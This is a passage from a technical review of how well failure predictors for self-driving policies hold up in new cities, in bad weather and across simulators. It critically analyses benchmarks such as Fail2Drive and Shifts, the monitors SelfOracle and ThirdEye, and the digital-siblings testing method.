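The ROC-AUC is also hard to interpret because it compares dangerous frames with safe frames from all routes, including routes with no failure and routes in different weather. A score that only recognised hard traffic situations would beat guessing. A score based only on elapsed time might too, because a collision ends the drive and Bench2Drive routes are short, so the hazard could come at a similar point in many of them. The comparison doesn't include a monitor based only on elapsed time, and the results don't compare dangerous with safe moments on the same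 route.

Even a false positive rate that transfers perfectly can be too high for daily use, because failures are far more common in these tests than on real roads. About 8 percent of the DriveTransformer frames were probably dangerous, judging by the average precision of another baseline that performed at chance level there. At that rate, and with the fixed threshold, roughly three in ten of SRP's alarm frames would precede a failure. If dangerous frames were a hundred times rarer, only about 1 in 250 would.

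On the new Bench2Drive routes, the researchers also removed one type of feature at a time from the trained DriveTransformer probe. Removing the map features lowered the ROC-AUC only from 0.807 to 0.794, but removing the ego features lowered it to 0.716. The probe seems to depend mainly on the car's own motion and plans, and much less on the shape of the road. That would make it less sensitive to a new road layout and may explain why the ranking survived, although the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

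### New roads with familiar hazards

A new route in CARLA can still contain hazards from the policy's training. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) reports that CARLA benchmarks reuse a small set of objects and usually test policies on the same types of scenario they were trained on. Its own benchmark has 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains an ordinary CARLA scenario and the other changes a single element. The changes fall into 17 new classes, such as animals crossing in place of pedestrians, or parked cars at odd angles.

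Seven learned driving policies had success rates on the changed routes that were, on average, 22.8 percent lower in relative terms than on the matching ordinary routes. The success rate of UniAD, one of the policies that SRP monitors, fell from 36.3 to 27.6 percent. A rule-based driver with access to the simulator's exact data still succeeded on 95.3 percent of the changed routes, so the new situations were solvable.

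The individual failures matter for monitoring because they would show up differently in the policy's features. In some, the policy doesn't detect the hazard. TransFuser++, which combines a camera with a laser scanner, drove into unfamiliar obstacles that were plainly visible in its laser data but that its object detector missed. A probe of its actor features might find no sign of the obstacle. In another scenario, where trucks or hay bales block the whole road, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle in its way but still planned to drive on at full speed. Here the policy's features do contain the relevant fact, and a probe could in principle learn to associate it with danger.

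A wall printed with a picture of a road is harder still. The four best policies succeeded almost every time on the matching ordinary routes, but none succeeded when the wall blocked the road. SimLingo, a policy built on a vision-language model, followed the road in the picture and identified a car in it. A policy that drives smoothly towards the wall doesn't keep changing its plan, so a temporal consistency score would probably stay low until the crash.

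Some failures appeared when objects were removed from a scene. PlanT 2.0, which receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, handled a roadworks site perfectly when traffic cones stood beside it but failed every time when only the large warning sign remained. It had apparently learned to react to the cones. A scene with fewer objects may not look unusual, so a novelty score could miss this failure too.

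Other changes were harmless, such as a construction site in a neighbouring lane or a crowd standing safely on the pavement, and most policies handled them well. A monitor that raised the alarm at everything new would give false alarms here, and the benchmark would penalise it for each one.

Fail2Drive would therefore be a demanding test for failure predictors. It includes new dangers and new but harmless scenes, each paired with an ordinary scene at the same place. The seven policies succeeded on between 28 and 61 percent of the changed routes, so researchers could compare safe and failed drives in unfamiliar situations. But Gerstenecker and colleagues test only driving policies, and no one appears to have published results for a failure predictor on these routes. SRP's transfer results show how well it works in new places but provide very little evidence about new kinds of hazard.

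### From Moscow to Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor

In the real world, a new city changes the roads, the traffic and drivers' habits all at once. The largest public test of this kind is *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021). It contains 600,000 ten-second scenes recorded by the self-driving cars of Yandex, a Russian technology company, in six places in Russia, Israel and the United States. A network receives the first five seconds of a scene, including the map and the positions of nearby vehicles, and predicts the paths of those vehicles over the next five.

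Forecasting is one part of a modular driving system, and an error here is a wrong forecast. Whether the car would have crashed depends on how its planner used the forecast. The test can still show whether a network's uncertainty tracks its errors in a new city.

The researchers trained their networks on dry-weather scenes from Moscow, then tested them on more dry scenes from Moscow and on scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. In one of their monitored systems, five networks each propose ten paths for a vehicle, and all five rate every path. If even the best paths get poor ratings, the system reports high uncertainty. Its average forecasting error rose from 1.03 metres in Moscow to 1.30 metres in the other cities, and its error at the end of the five-second forecast from 2.24 to 2.96 metres.

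The uncertainty scores barely differed between Moscow and the new cities. They distinguished the two with a ROC-AUC of 0.521, and no version of the method exceeded 0.545 on the test data. Malinin and colleagues suggest that the task may be too uncertain everywhere for the shift to stand out. In any city, the network can't predict which way a driver will turn at a junction if the driver isn't indicating.

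Within the new cities, however, the scores still picked out bad forecasts. The researchers replaced forecasts with the true paths, starting with the most uncertain ones, and measured the area under the curve of total error as it fell. A smaller area means a better ranking, and a random order would give an area of half the starting error. The error, which is based on the likelihood of the true path, started at 57.75 in Moscow and 95.00 in the other cities, so random orders would give areas of 28.9 and 47.5. The ensemble's areas were 9.20 and 16.85.

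By this calculation, the area was 32 percent of the random value in Moscow and 35 percent in the new cities, so the ranking weakened only slightly. The comparison is rough because a few very large errors can dominate this measure, but a single network and a second type of forecasting model show the same pattern. Uncertainty still helped find the forecasts that went wrong, although it was nearly useless for detecting that the car had left Moscow.

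A fixed threshold would work less well. The scores in the new cities were spread much like those in Moscow, so the old threshold would probably flag a similar share of forecasts in both places, even though more forecasts were wrong in the new cities. The system would miss more errors with no visible change in its alarm rate.

The design also changes the weather along with the city. The Moscow training and test scenes contain no rain, sleet or snow, while the scenes from the other cities include all three. Most of the change must come from the cities, because the published scene counts imply that at most 2,057 of the 9,939 scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, about a fifth, had any precipitation. The dataset also contains wet and snowy scenes from Moscow that the standard split leaves out. Testing on those would isolate the effect of weather, as testing on dry scenes from the other cities would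 for place. The dataset comes with tools for splitting it in other ways.

### Recognising a new city

*Forecasting the Past* introduces a different score that can detect the change of city and weather much better. An extra network takes the first half of a vehicle's recorded path and forecasts the second half, which the car has already observed. The monitor then calculates how much the network's last internal values would have to change to match the actual path. On the Shifts data, this *gradient score* separated the new conditions from dry Moscow with a ROC-AUC of 0.710, compared with 0.568 for the best earlier method. Using the size of the forecasting error alone gave about 0.51.

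A higher number on this test doesn't necessarily mean better failure prediction, because the number also rises when scenes from Tel Aviv with good forecasts get high scores. *Forecasting the Past* doesn't report whether its score correctly ranks good and bad forecasts within the new cities, a test on which the ensemble did fairly well.

The score also didn't consistently rise for unfamiliar driving. In a second experiment, on the Argoverse driving dataset, the researchers removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from the training data and treated those movements as new. The new movements often received lower gradient scores than the familiar ones, so an alarm triggered by high scores would often have missed them. The paper attributes the lower scores to training that did not converge properly.

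Other studies compare datasets recorded by different organisations. Gilles, Sabatini and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty estimation for Cross-dataset performance in Trajectory prediction*, tested two forecasting methods on four such datasets and used a new uncertainty estimate to improve the forecasts when the dataset changed. *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?* (2023) analyses forecasts at intersections from several datasets, including how sensitive an ensemble's uncertainty is to a change of dataset. These datasets differ in format as well as location. Argoverse records positions ten times a second in five-second scenes, while Shifts records them five times a second in ten-second scenes. A monitor could react to these format differences, which would not arise when a single company's car drives in a new town.

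A very large dataset may cover only a few independent places. In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues train a robot's failure predictor on a set of environments and derive guaranteed limits on both false alarms and misses. Any guarantee about new environments depends more on the number of environments in the data than on the number of frames.

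A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a sense of scale. Suppose someone tests a finished monitor in n environments, drawn at random from those it will meet. With 95 percent confidence, its true average error rate exceeds the measured one by no more than

√( ln 20 / 2n )

This margin is about 8 percentage points for 220 routes and 50 points for six cities, however many scenes each city contributes. The 600,000 scenes in Shifts can show that a monitor fails in a particular city, but six cities are too few to establish that it will work in a new city.

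### Predictors that remember places

Some predictors aren't designed to work in new places. In *Learn from experience*, Gurău, Rao and colleagues (2017) built one that uses a record of where a car's pedestrian detector has failed before. Their test vehicle drove the same route in Milton Keynes, England, eight times over six months, covering 60 kilometres in total. A laser-based detector checked the results of the camera-based one, so the researchers didn't need to label most of the images by hand.

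For each location, the system estimates θ, the probability that a detection there is correct. It starts with a uniform distribution, in which every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After k correct detections out of n, the estimate becomes a beta distribution:

θ ~ Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

The car then calculates the probability that θ is below a chosen standard, such as 0.6. If wrongly driving itself is as bad as wrongly asking for help, the car hands control to a person whenever that probability exceeds 50 percent. With six correct detections out of seven, the probability is about 11 percent, so the car drives itself.

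At a place the car has never visited, the distribution of θ is still uniform between 0 and 1, so the probability that θ is below 0.6 is 60 percent and the car asks for help. It would do so at every point of a new city. This is cautious, but it doesn't show which streets are dangerous. The predictor carries nothing over from other places, so it can't tell the new streets apart until the car has driven them with a person ready to take over.

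Unlike SRP, the simpler version of this predictor can warn the driver before a trip on a known route begins, because it needs only the planned route. Gurău and colleagues cite research in which people took up to 15 seconds to resume control and up to 40 seconds to stabilise the car, so a warning of under two seconds looks very short. A second version also compares the current camera image with earlier ones and uses only the visits that looked similar. When both versions let the car drive itself for half of the route, the rate of wrongly trusting the detector was 15.9 percent with the image comparison and 18.4 percent without it.

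The researchers always tested on one of the eight drives and built the memory from the other seven. They therefore tested it on new days, but only on a familiar road. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* aims to avoid this restriction by learning how perception errors lead to failed plans, without a separate failure record for each place. A company could also combine the two approaches by using a general monitor for its first weeks in a city and adding local records as its cars collect them.

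### Robotaxis in new cities

Robotaxi companies now face this problem on public roads. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that Waymo was deploying driverless cars to 15 US cities so far, and that the cars kept encountering unexpected situations they weren't prepared for. A growing fleet would encounter more of these even at the same rate per mile, so a rising count doesn't by itself mean that the cars cope worse in new cities.

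These reports also don't show how well the cars' onboard monitors performed. A car may stop in a confusing street because its monitor worked as intended or because its driving policy found no path. To tell which, outsiders would need the monitor's scores from before each incident and its alarms during ordinary driving in the same city.

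## Do predictors keep working in bad weather and poor light?

In simulators, predictors tuned in sunshine warn of most of the failures that rain, snow, fog and darkness cause. The same experiments give much weaker evidence that these predictors can distinguish safe from dangerous driving within one kind of weather. False alarms are also more common in bad weather, even light rain.

### From sunny laps to storms

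Most of these experiments follow the same design. Researchers train a driving policy on clear-weather laps of a simulated track, train the predictor on images from the same laps, and set the alarm threshold using the predictor's clear-weather scores. The policy then drives in worsening weather until it leaves the road, and they count how many of its failures came with a warning.

Stocco and Calzana used this design to test SelfOracle, which scores each camera image by its reconstruction error. They recorded ten sunny laps on each of three Udacity tracks (Lake, Jungle and Mountain) and trained three policies: DAVE-2 and the community-built Epoch and Chauffeur. All three could drive several sunny laps without failing.

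Each policy then drove two laps of each track in eight conditions, for a total of 72 runs. The conditions were sunshine, rain, snow, fog, a day-night cycle, and that cycle combined with rain, snow or fog. The weather's intensity rose and fell in a 60-second loop, with rain ranging from 100 to 10,000 drops per second, so every run with rain, snow or fog included both mild and severe weather.

The best version of SelfOracle used a variational autoencoder, an autoencoder that also learns the distribution of its compressed descriptions of normal images. With a threshold meant to allow 5 percent false positives, it warned of 405 of the 526 failures that followed a clear stretch of driving, or 77 percent. Its false positive rate was 4.6 percent in sunshine and 11.9 percent in bad weather. With a threshold meant to allow 1 percent, it caught 56 percent of those failures, and its false positive rate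 was 0.2 percent in sunshine and 5.2 percent in bad weather. DeepRoad, an older method that measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, caught only 33 percent at the 5 percent threshold.

Another version ranked failures well but had a poorly placed threshold. It used a recurrent network to predict each image from the ones before it. Its ROC-AUC was 0.915, close to the autoencoder's 0.924, but it caught only 10 percent of failures at the 5 percent setting. It also raised almost no false alarms in sunshine, where it should have raised some, so the threshold from the fitted Gamma curve was evidently too high even before the weather changed.

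### How long the alarm stayed on

The 11.9 percent figure depends on which windows are counted. Stocco and Calzana assume that an alarm starts a recovery procedure, so further alarms in a row make no difference and they don't count those windows. They list 16,242 safe windows of about three seconds each for a version of SelfOracle that never raised an alarm, but only 8,649 for the variational autoencoder (1,027 false alarms and 7,622 quiet windows). The difference suggests that they left out about 7,600 windows.

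If the researchers applied the rule as they describe it, the missing 7,593 windows were all continued alarms, and the alarm was on during 53 percent of safe driving in bad weather. The same calculation for the stricter threshold gives 31 percent.

These long alarms look like reactions to the weather itself. The average false alarm lasted a little under half a minute. At the simulator's frame rate, the bad-weather laps contain roughly 1,000 of the 60-second weather loops, so there was about one false alarm per loop. This pattern would appear if the alarm came on as each shower grew heavy and went off as the shower faded, whether or not the car was in danger.

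The corrected false positive rates also imply a ROC-AUC well below the reported 0.924. Plotting the two rates against the matching recalls and joining the points with straight lines gives about 0.65. The true value could be as high as 0.81, depending on what happens at thresholds between the published ones. The 0.65 doesn't measure how well the predictor separates failures from non-failures within a single weather condition, because the calculation pools all seven kinds of bad weather and every intensity.

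SelfOracle's only input is the camera image, so it can't account for how well a policy copes with the weather. The Chauffeur policy had 121 predictable failures, compared with 196 for DAVE-2 and 209 for Epoch. About a third of SelfOracle's alarms preceded a failure when DAVE-2 or Epoch was driving, but only a fifth did when Chauffeur was. Improving the policy makes a larger share of the alarms false unless the monitor also improves.

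### Attention maps and ensembles

Stocco and colleagues tested their attention-map monitor, ThirdEye, in 2022 with DAVE-2 as the only policy. They used three sets of one-lap runs:

- 21 laps in heavy weather from the SelfOracle experiment, where the light changes sharply as well.
- 30 laps in milder weather under a bright sky, with rain, fog or snow at ten levels of intensity.
- 20 sunny laps driven by deliberately damaged versions of DAVE-2, for example one trained on wrongly labelled images.

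These laps contain 349 failures, about a third of them caused by weather. In 2024, Grewal and colleagues reused the three sets to test predictive uncertainty and counted 265 failures. Both studies set the threshold as SelfOracle does, by fitting a Gamma curve to scores from sunny laps.

The table gives recall, then *precision*, the share of alarms that preceded a failure. Each figure is an average over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead. The ThirdEye figures are for the version that scores the change from one attention map to the next.

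| Test | Monitor | Intended false alarm rate | Heavy weather | Milder weather | Damaged policies in sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | ThirdEye | 5% | 100% / 30% | 96% / 34% | 100% / 69% |
| 2022 | SelfOracle | 5% | 87% / 23% | 98% / 23% | 74% / 48% |
| 2024 | ThirdEye | 5% | 94% / 19% | 75% / 12% | 95% / 43% |
| 2024 | SelfOracle | 1% | 95% / 72% | 84% / 44% | 57% / 65% |
| 2024 | Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 1% | 96% / 22% | 83% / 26% | 95% / 63% |
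| 2024 | Ensemble of 5 | 0.1% | 100% / 42% | 89% / 91% | 92% / 100% |
| 2024 | Ensemble of 50 | 0.1% | 100% / 100% | 90% / 91% | 93% / 98% |

The ensembles did best overall. The small ensemble matched the large one except in heavy weather, and it needed only 2.5 milliseconds per image. ThirdEye was about 105 times slower because it has to compute an attention map for every image.

The choice of test mattered about as much as the choice of monitor. ThirdEye clearly beat SelfOracle in 2022. In 2024 it did worse than SelfOracle in both kinds of weather, although it still had higher recall on the damaged policies. Grewal and colleagues attribute the change to time windows, because they calculated the real frame rate of each run, whereas the earlier study always used windows of 15 frames. SelfOracle also had a stricter threshold in 2024.

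Grewal and colleagues tried five thresholds for each monitor, with intended false alarm rates from 5 percent down to 0.001 percent, and report results for the one that worked best on the test laps. Developers couldn't choose a threshold this way for a deployed car. This matters more for Monte Carlo dropout, which got worse at the three strictest thresholds, than for the ensembles, which did well at all five.

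Neither paper reports a measured false positive rate. Both describe counting false alarms on sunny laps, but both also describe measuring precision in anomalous conditions, which is hard to reconcile. The published tables combine results for rain, snow, fog and darkness, so they can't show whether a monitor that works in fog also works at night.

### Detecting danger or detecting rain?

If false alarms are counted only on sunny laps, a program that detects nothing but rain would score 100 percent on both recall and precision. The 50-network ensemble got the same scores in heavy weather, so they don't show whether it does more than detect weather.

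The timing of alarms hints that the predictors may be detecting bad weather itself. It rains just as hard three seconds before a failure as one second before, so a rain detector should do equally well at both points. In heavy weather, the 50-network ensemble caught every failure one, two and three seconds ahead. SelfOracle's performance in the first experiment also barely fell when it had to warn up to six seconds ahead. Stocco and Calzana found this surprising and caution that the steadily worsening weather on their tracks may explain it.

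In milder weather, the ensemble's recall fell from 100 percent two seconds before failure to 70 percent at three seconds, which looks more like a response to approaching danger. But ThirdEye and SelfOracle also had a recall of only 62 percent at three seconds, down from 94 and 93 percent in the 2022 test of the same laps. ThirdEye used the same threshold rule in both tests, so at least part of the drop probably comes from the new time windows.

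The damaged policies may not avoid the problem, even though they fail in ordinary sunshine. They are damaged for the whole lap, while the sunny laps used for the threshold come from an undamaged policy. A monitor that reads the policy's internals could therefore score well by recognising a badly trained network, even if it couldn't predict when the car would leave the road. Stocco and colleagues attribute ThirdEye's steady recall on these laps to high uncertainty inside the damaged networks throughout.

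SelfOracle can't use that shortcut, and it detected fewer of these failures. In one example, a damaged policy drove straight on at a right-hand bend. ThirdEye's score jumped a few seconds earlier, but SelfOracle's rose above the threshold only once the car was off the road and the camera was recording an unfamiliar scene.

Grewal and colleagues trained new, sound networks for their ensembles but applied them to laps recorded in the earlier studies. The ensemble scores on these laps therefore seem to measure how much the new networks disagree about the recorded images, not how uncertain the driving policy was. The scores may still reveal a car drifting into an unusual position.

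The laps in milder conditions already provide most of the data needed for a better test. If the policy completes a lap in 20 percent rain without failing, every alarm on that lap is false. At intensities where it fails only at some bends, researchers could compare the moments before those failures with safe moments in the same rain. Repeating this at each intensity would measure how well a predictor distinguishes imminent failures from safe driving when the weather is the same.

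### False alarms in light rain

One small experiment comes close to measuring false alarms in harmless weather. In *Towards Anomaly Detectors that Learn Continuously*, Stocco and Tonella (2020) drove DAVE-2 around the Lake track in rain at 1 to 10 percent of the earlier maximum intensity and halved the top speed to 15 miles per hour. The car left the road or crashed only twice, and SelfOracle's autoencoder predicted both failures.

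The policy drove well in light rain, but the autoencoder raised more false alarms because the conditions were unlike its training data. With its threshold unchanged, its false positive rate was 13.5 percent, compared with 5.1 percent in sunshine. At the higher rate, an hour of safe driving would include about eight minutes of false alarms.

Stocco and Tonella trace this to a mismatch between the monitor and the policy. The monitor is useful only if it tolerates roughly the same changes as the policy. If it tolerates fewer, it raises false alarms, and if it tolerates more, it misses failures. Two separately trained networks are hard to match in this way, so Stocco and Tonella propose to keep retraining the monitor on the conditions the car encounters in use.

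The new images need no labels, because an autoencoder learns only to reproduce its input. The difficulty is deciding which images to learn from, since training on the moments before a crash would teach the monitor that they are normal. The researchers therefore look for alarms that the car's own behaviour contradicts. They tried two ways to do this:

- Monte Carlo dropout, which treats an alarm as false if the policy's steering angles vary little.
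- Lane position, which treats an alarm as false if the car is less than 1.5 metres from the centre of its path.

Dropout identified 134 of the 143 false alarms in the rain, and lane position identified 65. After retraining, the false positive rate in light rain fell to 1.05 percent, and the monitor still predicted both failures. Two failures are too few to show that its recall didn't drop, because a monitor that catches only half of all failures would catch both a quarter of the time. The researchers also tested the retrained monitor on the same track in the same kind of rain, so the result doesn't show that it would work better in snow or in rain elsewhere.

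Selecting images by the policy's confidence brings back the shared-cause problem. If fog makes the policy confidently wrong, this method counts the alarm as false and trains the monitor to treat the fog as normal. Stocco and Tonella warn of this risk themselves. Lane position is a more independent check, but it reveals an error only after the car has started to drift.

### Weighted retraining and what it forgets

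The 2020 method has another cost. It makes extra copies of the images that caused false alarms, and the autoencoder can then get worse at reconstructing images it used to handle well. Machine learning researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. Stocco and Tonella (2021), in *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, replace the copies with weights. The retrained autoencoder minimises

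L = Σ wᵢ · d(xᵢ, xᵢ′)

where d is the reconstruction error of image xᵢ and the weight wᵢ comes from that image's error before retraining. An image with an error of 0.08 would then count four times as much as one with an error of 0.02. The familiar images stay in the training data with low weights, which should limit how much the network forgets.

The researchers measure forgetting as the average absolute change in reconstruction error on images that were below the alarm threshold before retraining. Because the change is absolute, a drop in error also counts as forgetting.

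They compared copying with weighting on all three tracks. The table shows results for two of Stocco and Tonella's autoencoders, which compress each image to 2 or 16 numbers. In both cases, they selected the images by lane position. The figures are averages over the tracks. Recall is for warnings up to three seconds before a failure, in rain that grew heavy enough to cause failures.

| Autoencoder | Retraining | False alarms in sun | Forgetting | Recall in rain |
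|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 numbers | None | 143 | – | 48% |
| 2 numbers | Copying | 67 | 67 | 57% |
| 2 numbers | Weighting | 58 | 50 | 56% |
| 16 numbers | None | 149 | – | 73% |
| 16 numbers | Copying | 9 | 42 | 90% |
| 16 numbers | Weighting | 3 | 34 | 91% |

Weighting removed more false alarms than copying and caused less forgetting. Across all the versions tested, it cut sunny false alarms by between 43 and 98 percent on average. The forgetting was noticeable but moderate. For a related autoencoder with 16 numbers, the average error changed by about 40 units, while the alarm thresholds on the three tracks lay between 253 and 326. Copying sometimes made the monitor worse. On one stretch of the Lake track, it pushed many previously accepted images over the threshold, and on the Mountain track one version raised more false alarms after retraining than before.

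The rise in recall is weak evidence of better prediction in rain, because retraining may only have made the monitor better at recognizing sunny conditions. The study retrained it on false alarms from sunny laps and used no rain data. It also counted false alarms only in sunshine, so its ROC-AUC, which rose from 0.84 to 0.95 for the larger autoencoder, measures how well the monitor separates dangerous moments in rain from safe ones in sunshine.

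Weighted retraining didn't always raise recall, either. On the Jungle track, one of the small autoencoders caught 36 percent of failures before retraining and 28 percent afterwards. The 2021 study therefore supports weighting as a way to reduce false alarms in familiar conditions. The only evidence for adapting to new weather is still the 2020 experiment, which covered one track and two failures.

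### Storms on real streets

A game engine drew all the weather in these experiments. Stocco and Calzana describe particles that fall in front of the camera and a sky that changes brightness. Real rain also leaves drops on the lens, reflects headlights and makes the road slippery. A monitor that uses only images can't detect a loss of grip directly, and a slippery road could cause a failure while the image looks only mildly unusual.

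Storms can also block the road. Waymo suspended its driverless service in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 November 2026 because of heavy rain and local flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). Several robotaxis had been unable to get through flooded streets and had caused traffic jams, Campbell reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). An incident register, The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), lists one car that blocked a flooded junction and another that the water disabled. According to the register, Waymo said it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before the suspension.

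Five days later, on 23 November, Waymo began a second pause ahead of storms forecast for Thanksgiving week, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The company cited the forecasts, exceptionally high tides and official safety warnings. The city had asked people to avoid nonessential travel.

A decision to suspend service based on a forecast works like a novelty detector for a whole region. It doesn't need to tell safe streets from dangerous ones, because the company accepts the loss of every trip in the area. The cars that got stuck on 18 November were already driving in the storm and had to tell flooded streets from wet ones, a harder problem that requires within-condition discrimination. It is unclear from the news reports whether an onboard monitor gave any warning.

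## Does a failure predicted in one simulator also occur in another?

A failure predicted in one simulator often doesn't occur in another, even when the road and the driving policy are the same. Failures that occur in two simulators are more likely to recur in a third, and several testing methods rely on this. But these methods apply pass-or-fail results for whole drives from one simulator to another, and they provide almost no evidence on whether a failure predictor's score or threshold would still work in a second simulator.

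### Why the same road gives different results

In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) had one lane-keeping policy drive the same 70-metre road with three bends in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in BeamNG and in the simulator of Donkey Car, an open-source kit for building small self-driving cars.

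Rendering causes some of these differences. Each simulator draws the road with its own textures, lighting and camera view, so the policy receives different images. In BeamNG, cars often switched to the left lane shortly before the end of a road, which they didn't do in the other two simulators. This may be because of how BeamNG draws the road's end.

The same command can also move the car differently in different simulators because their vehicle physics differ. BeamNG models a car as many small masses connected by springs, so its body can bend, while Udacity and Donkey Car treat the car as rigid. Udacity's car seemed unable to steer as sharply as the others.

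Timing can add to these differences, because a policy that receives an image late steers for a position the car has already left. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) connected a pedestrian-warning system to the commercial simulator Pro-SiVIC, which sent it new data every 40 milliseconds. The system missed about one message in five. To limit the effect, the researchers ran each scenario 20 times and used the most common result.

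### One simulator can disagree with itself

A test is *flaky* if repeated runs of it give different verdicts. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), Amini, Naseri and Nejati looked for flaky tests in two widely used open-source simulators. Flaky tests were common and could significantly change the results of automated test searches, according to the summary in *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023). *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, rendering and programs running in parallel as possible causes.

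Estimates of how many tests are flaky vary widely. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin observed potential flakiness in a third of their CARLA scenarios in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (2025). *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) gives only 1 to 5 percent for its own tests, depending on what counts as a failure.

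This variation limits how well two simulators can agree. If a policy fails on a difficult road in 70 percent of runs in both simulators, a single run in each will have the same outcome only 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), even though the simulators behave identically. Researchers who run each test once can easily mistake this randomness for a difference between simulators.

### A pedestrian warning in two commercial simulators

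Borg and colleagues made one of the first direct comparisons, using the commercial simulators Pro-SiVIC and PreScan. Their warning system, PeVi, alerts the driver to pedestrians ahead but doesn't brake. A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, position and direction to produce 400 collisions or near misses in each simulator. The researchers counted a collision or near miss as a safety violation if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. They then ran each set of scenarios in the other simulator.

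Of the 236 violations from Pro-SiVIC, 212 (90 percent) recurred in PreScan, but only 78 of the 229 from PreScan (34 percent) recurred in Pro-SiVIC. Of the 171 scenarios in which PeVi had detected the pedestrian in PreScan, 38 (22 percent) also became violations in Pro-SiVIC, so a violation in PreScan raised the chance of one in Pro-SiVIC only from 22 to 34 percent.

Of the 151 PreScan violations that didn't recur, 106 disappeared because of differences in movement: the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other. In the other 45, they still came close, but PeVi detected the pedestrian. The researchers had already simplified the scene to a straight road without buildings or shadows, so the simulators would probably not agree more in more complex traffic.

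The explanations suggested for PeVi's failures also differed between the two simulators. The only rule that held in both was that PeVi failed in every generated scenario where the car drove at 72 km/h or faster.

### Digital siblings

Biagiola and colleagues tried to make use of such disagreements. They chose BeamNG and Udacity as the siblings and checked the combined results against a digital twin, the Donkey Car simulator, which models a 1:16-scale electric car. How well that twin matches the physical car is a separate question. The method and its evaluation have five steps:

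1. Train one policy on equal numbers of images from all three simulators. An autopilot that knows the exact shape of the road supplies the steering angles.
2. Generate test roads separately in each sibling. A search program keeps altering roads to find ones on which the car leaves its lane or comes close to it. It sorts them into the cells of a grid by their number of turns and sharpest curvature.
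3. Run BeamNG's roads in Udacity and Udacity's roads in BeamNG, so that both grids contain the same tests.
4. Calculate the share of failed tests in each cell for each sibling, then multiply the two shares: p = p(BeamNG) × p(Udacity).
5. Run the same roads in the twin and compare its failure rate with p in each cell.

Multiplying the two siblings' failure rates removes failures that occur in only one of them. For example, on roads with three turns and a curvature of 0.25, DAVE-2 failed in Udacity but never in BeamNG, so p was 0, and it completed all of these roads in the twin. On roads with one turn and a curvature of 0.23, it always failed in both siblings and failed half the time in the twin. The product is better for ranking cells than for estimating failure rates. If the car fails in half the tests in all three simulators, p is only 0.25, half the twin's failure rate.

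The researchers tested two versions of each policy, one driving on ordinary simulator images and the other on *pseudo-real* images, which a neural network had altered to resemble photographs from a small physical track. The table shows the correlation between each failure map and the twin's map, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Policy | Images | BeamNG alone | Udacity alone | Both siblings |
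|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | Simulated | 0.650 | 0.583 | 0.710 |
| Chauffeur | Simulated | 0.733 | 0.588 | 0.700 |
| Epoch | Simulated | 0.561 | 0.428 | 0.571 |
| DAVE-2 | Pseudo-real | 0.391 | 0.377 | 0.457 |
| Chauffeur | Pseudo-real | 0.417 | 0.337 | 0.422 |
| Epoch | Pseudo-real | 0.469 | 0.521 | 0.450 |

Combining the siblings gave a higher correlation than either simulator alone in four of the six comparisons, but usually not by much. On average, the combined correlation was 0.079 higher than Udacity's and only 0.015 higher than BeamNG's. The published p-values imply roughly 80 cells per map, so the 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.65 runs from about 0.50 to 0.76, and differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little. Using both siblings mainly protects a tester from choosing the worse one, which the tester can't identify without a twin.

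Even a correlation of 0.71 accounts for only about half of the variation between cells. Correlations were lower with pseudo-real images, although these should have made the three simulators look more alike. Rendering may not be the main cause of the disagreement, or the image translation may have added distortions. The comparison is only weak evidence for either explanation, because the two versions of each policy are different networks with different failures.

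Combining two simulators helps most when one overestimates a driving model's errors and the other underestimates them. DAVE-2's steering errors on pseudo-real images were smaller in BeamNG than in the digital twin, and larger in Udacity. Pooling the errors from BeamNG and Udacity gave a distribution much closer to the twin's than either simulator's alone. If both simulators had underestimated the errors, pooling couldn't have corrected the underestimate.

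The researchers also replaced the failure rates with a graded measure, the car's greatest distance from the lane centre. For Chauffeur on simulated images, this predicted much better which cells contained failures in the twin. The area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and guessing would score roughly 0.1 to 0.2, rose from 0.742 to 0.940 for the two siblings together. For the other two policies on simulated images, the area fell slightly. Near misses in one simulator can help predict failures in another, but not consistently.

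### Searching in several simulators at once

The siblings' search programs can spend much of their time on roads that cause failures in only one simulator, because their results are compared only after the search. MultiSim, by Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, runs every candidate road in two simulators during the search and favours roads on which the car strays far from the lane centre, by similar distances, in both.

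A failure counts as *valid* only if it also occurs in a simulator that the search didn't use. The researchers rerun the road there five times, and the policy must fail every time. Failures from a single-simulator search must pass this test in both of the other simulators. On average, 70 percent of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65 percent for the siblings method and 47 percent for single-simulator searches.

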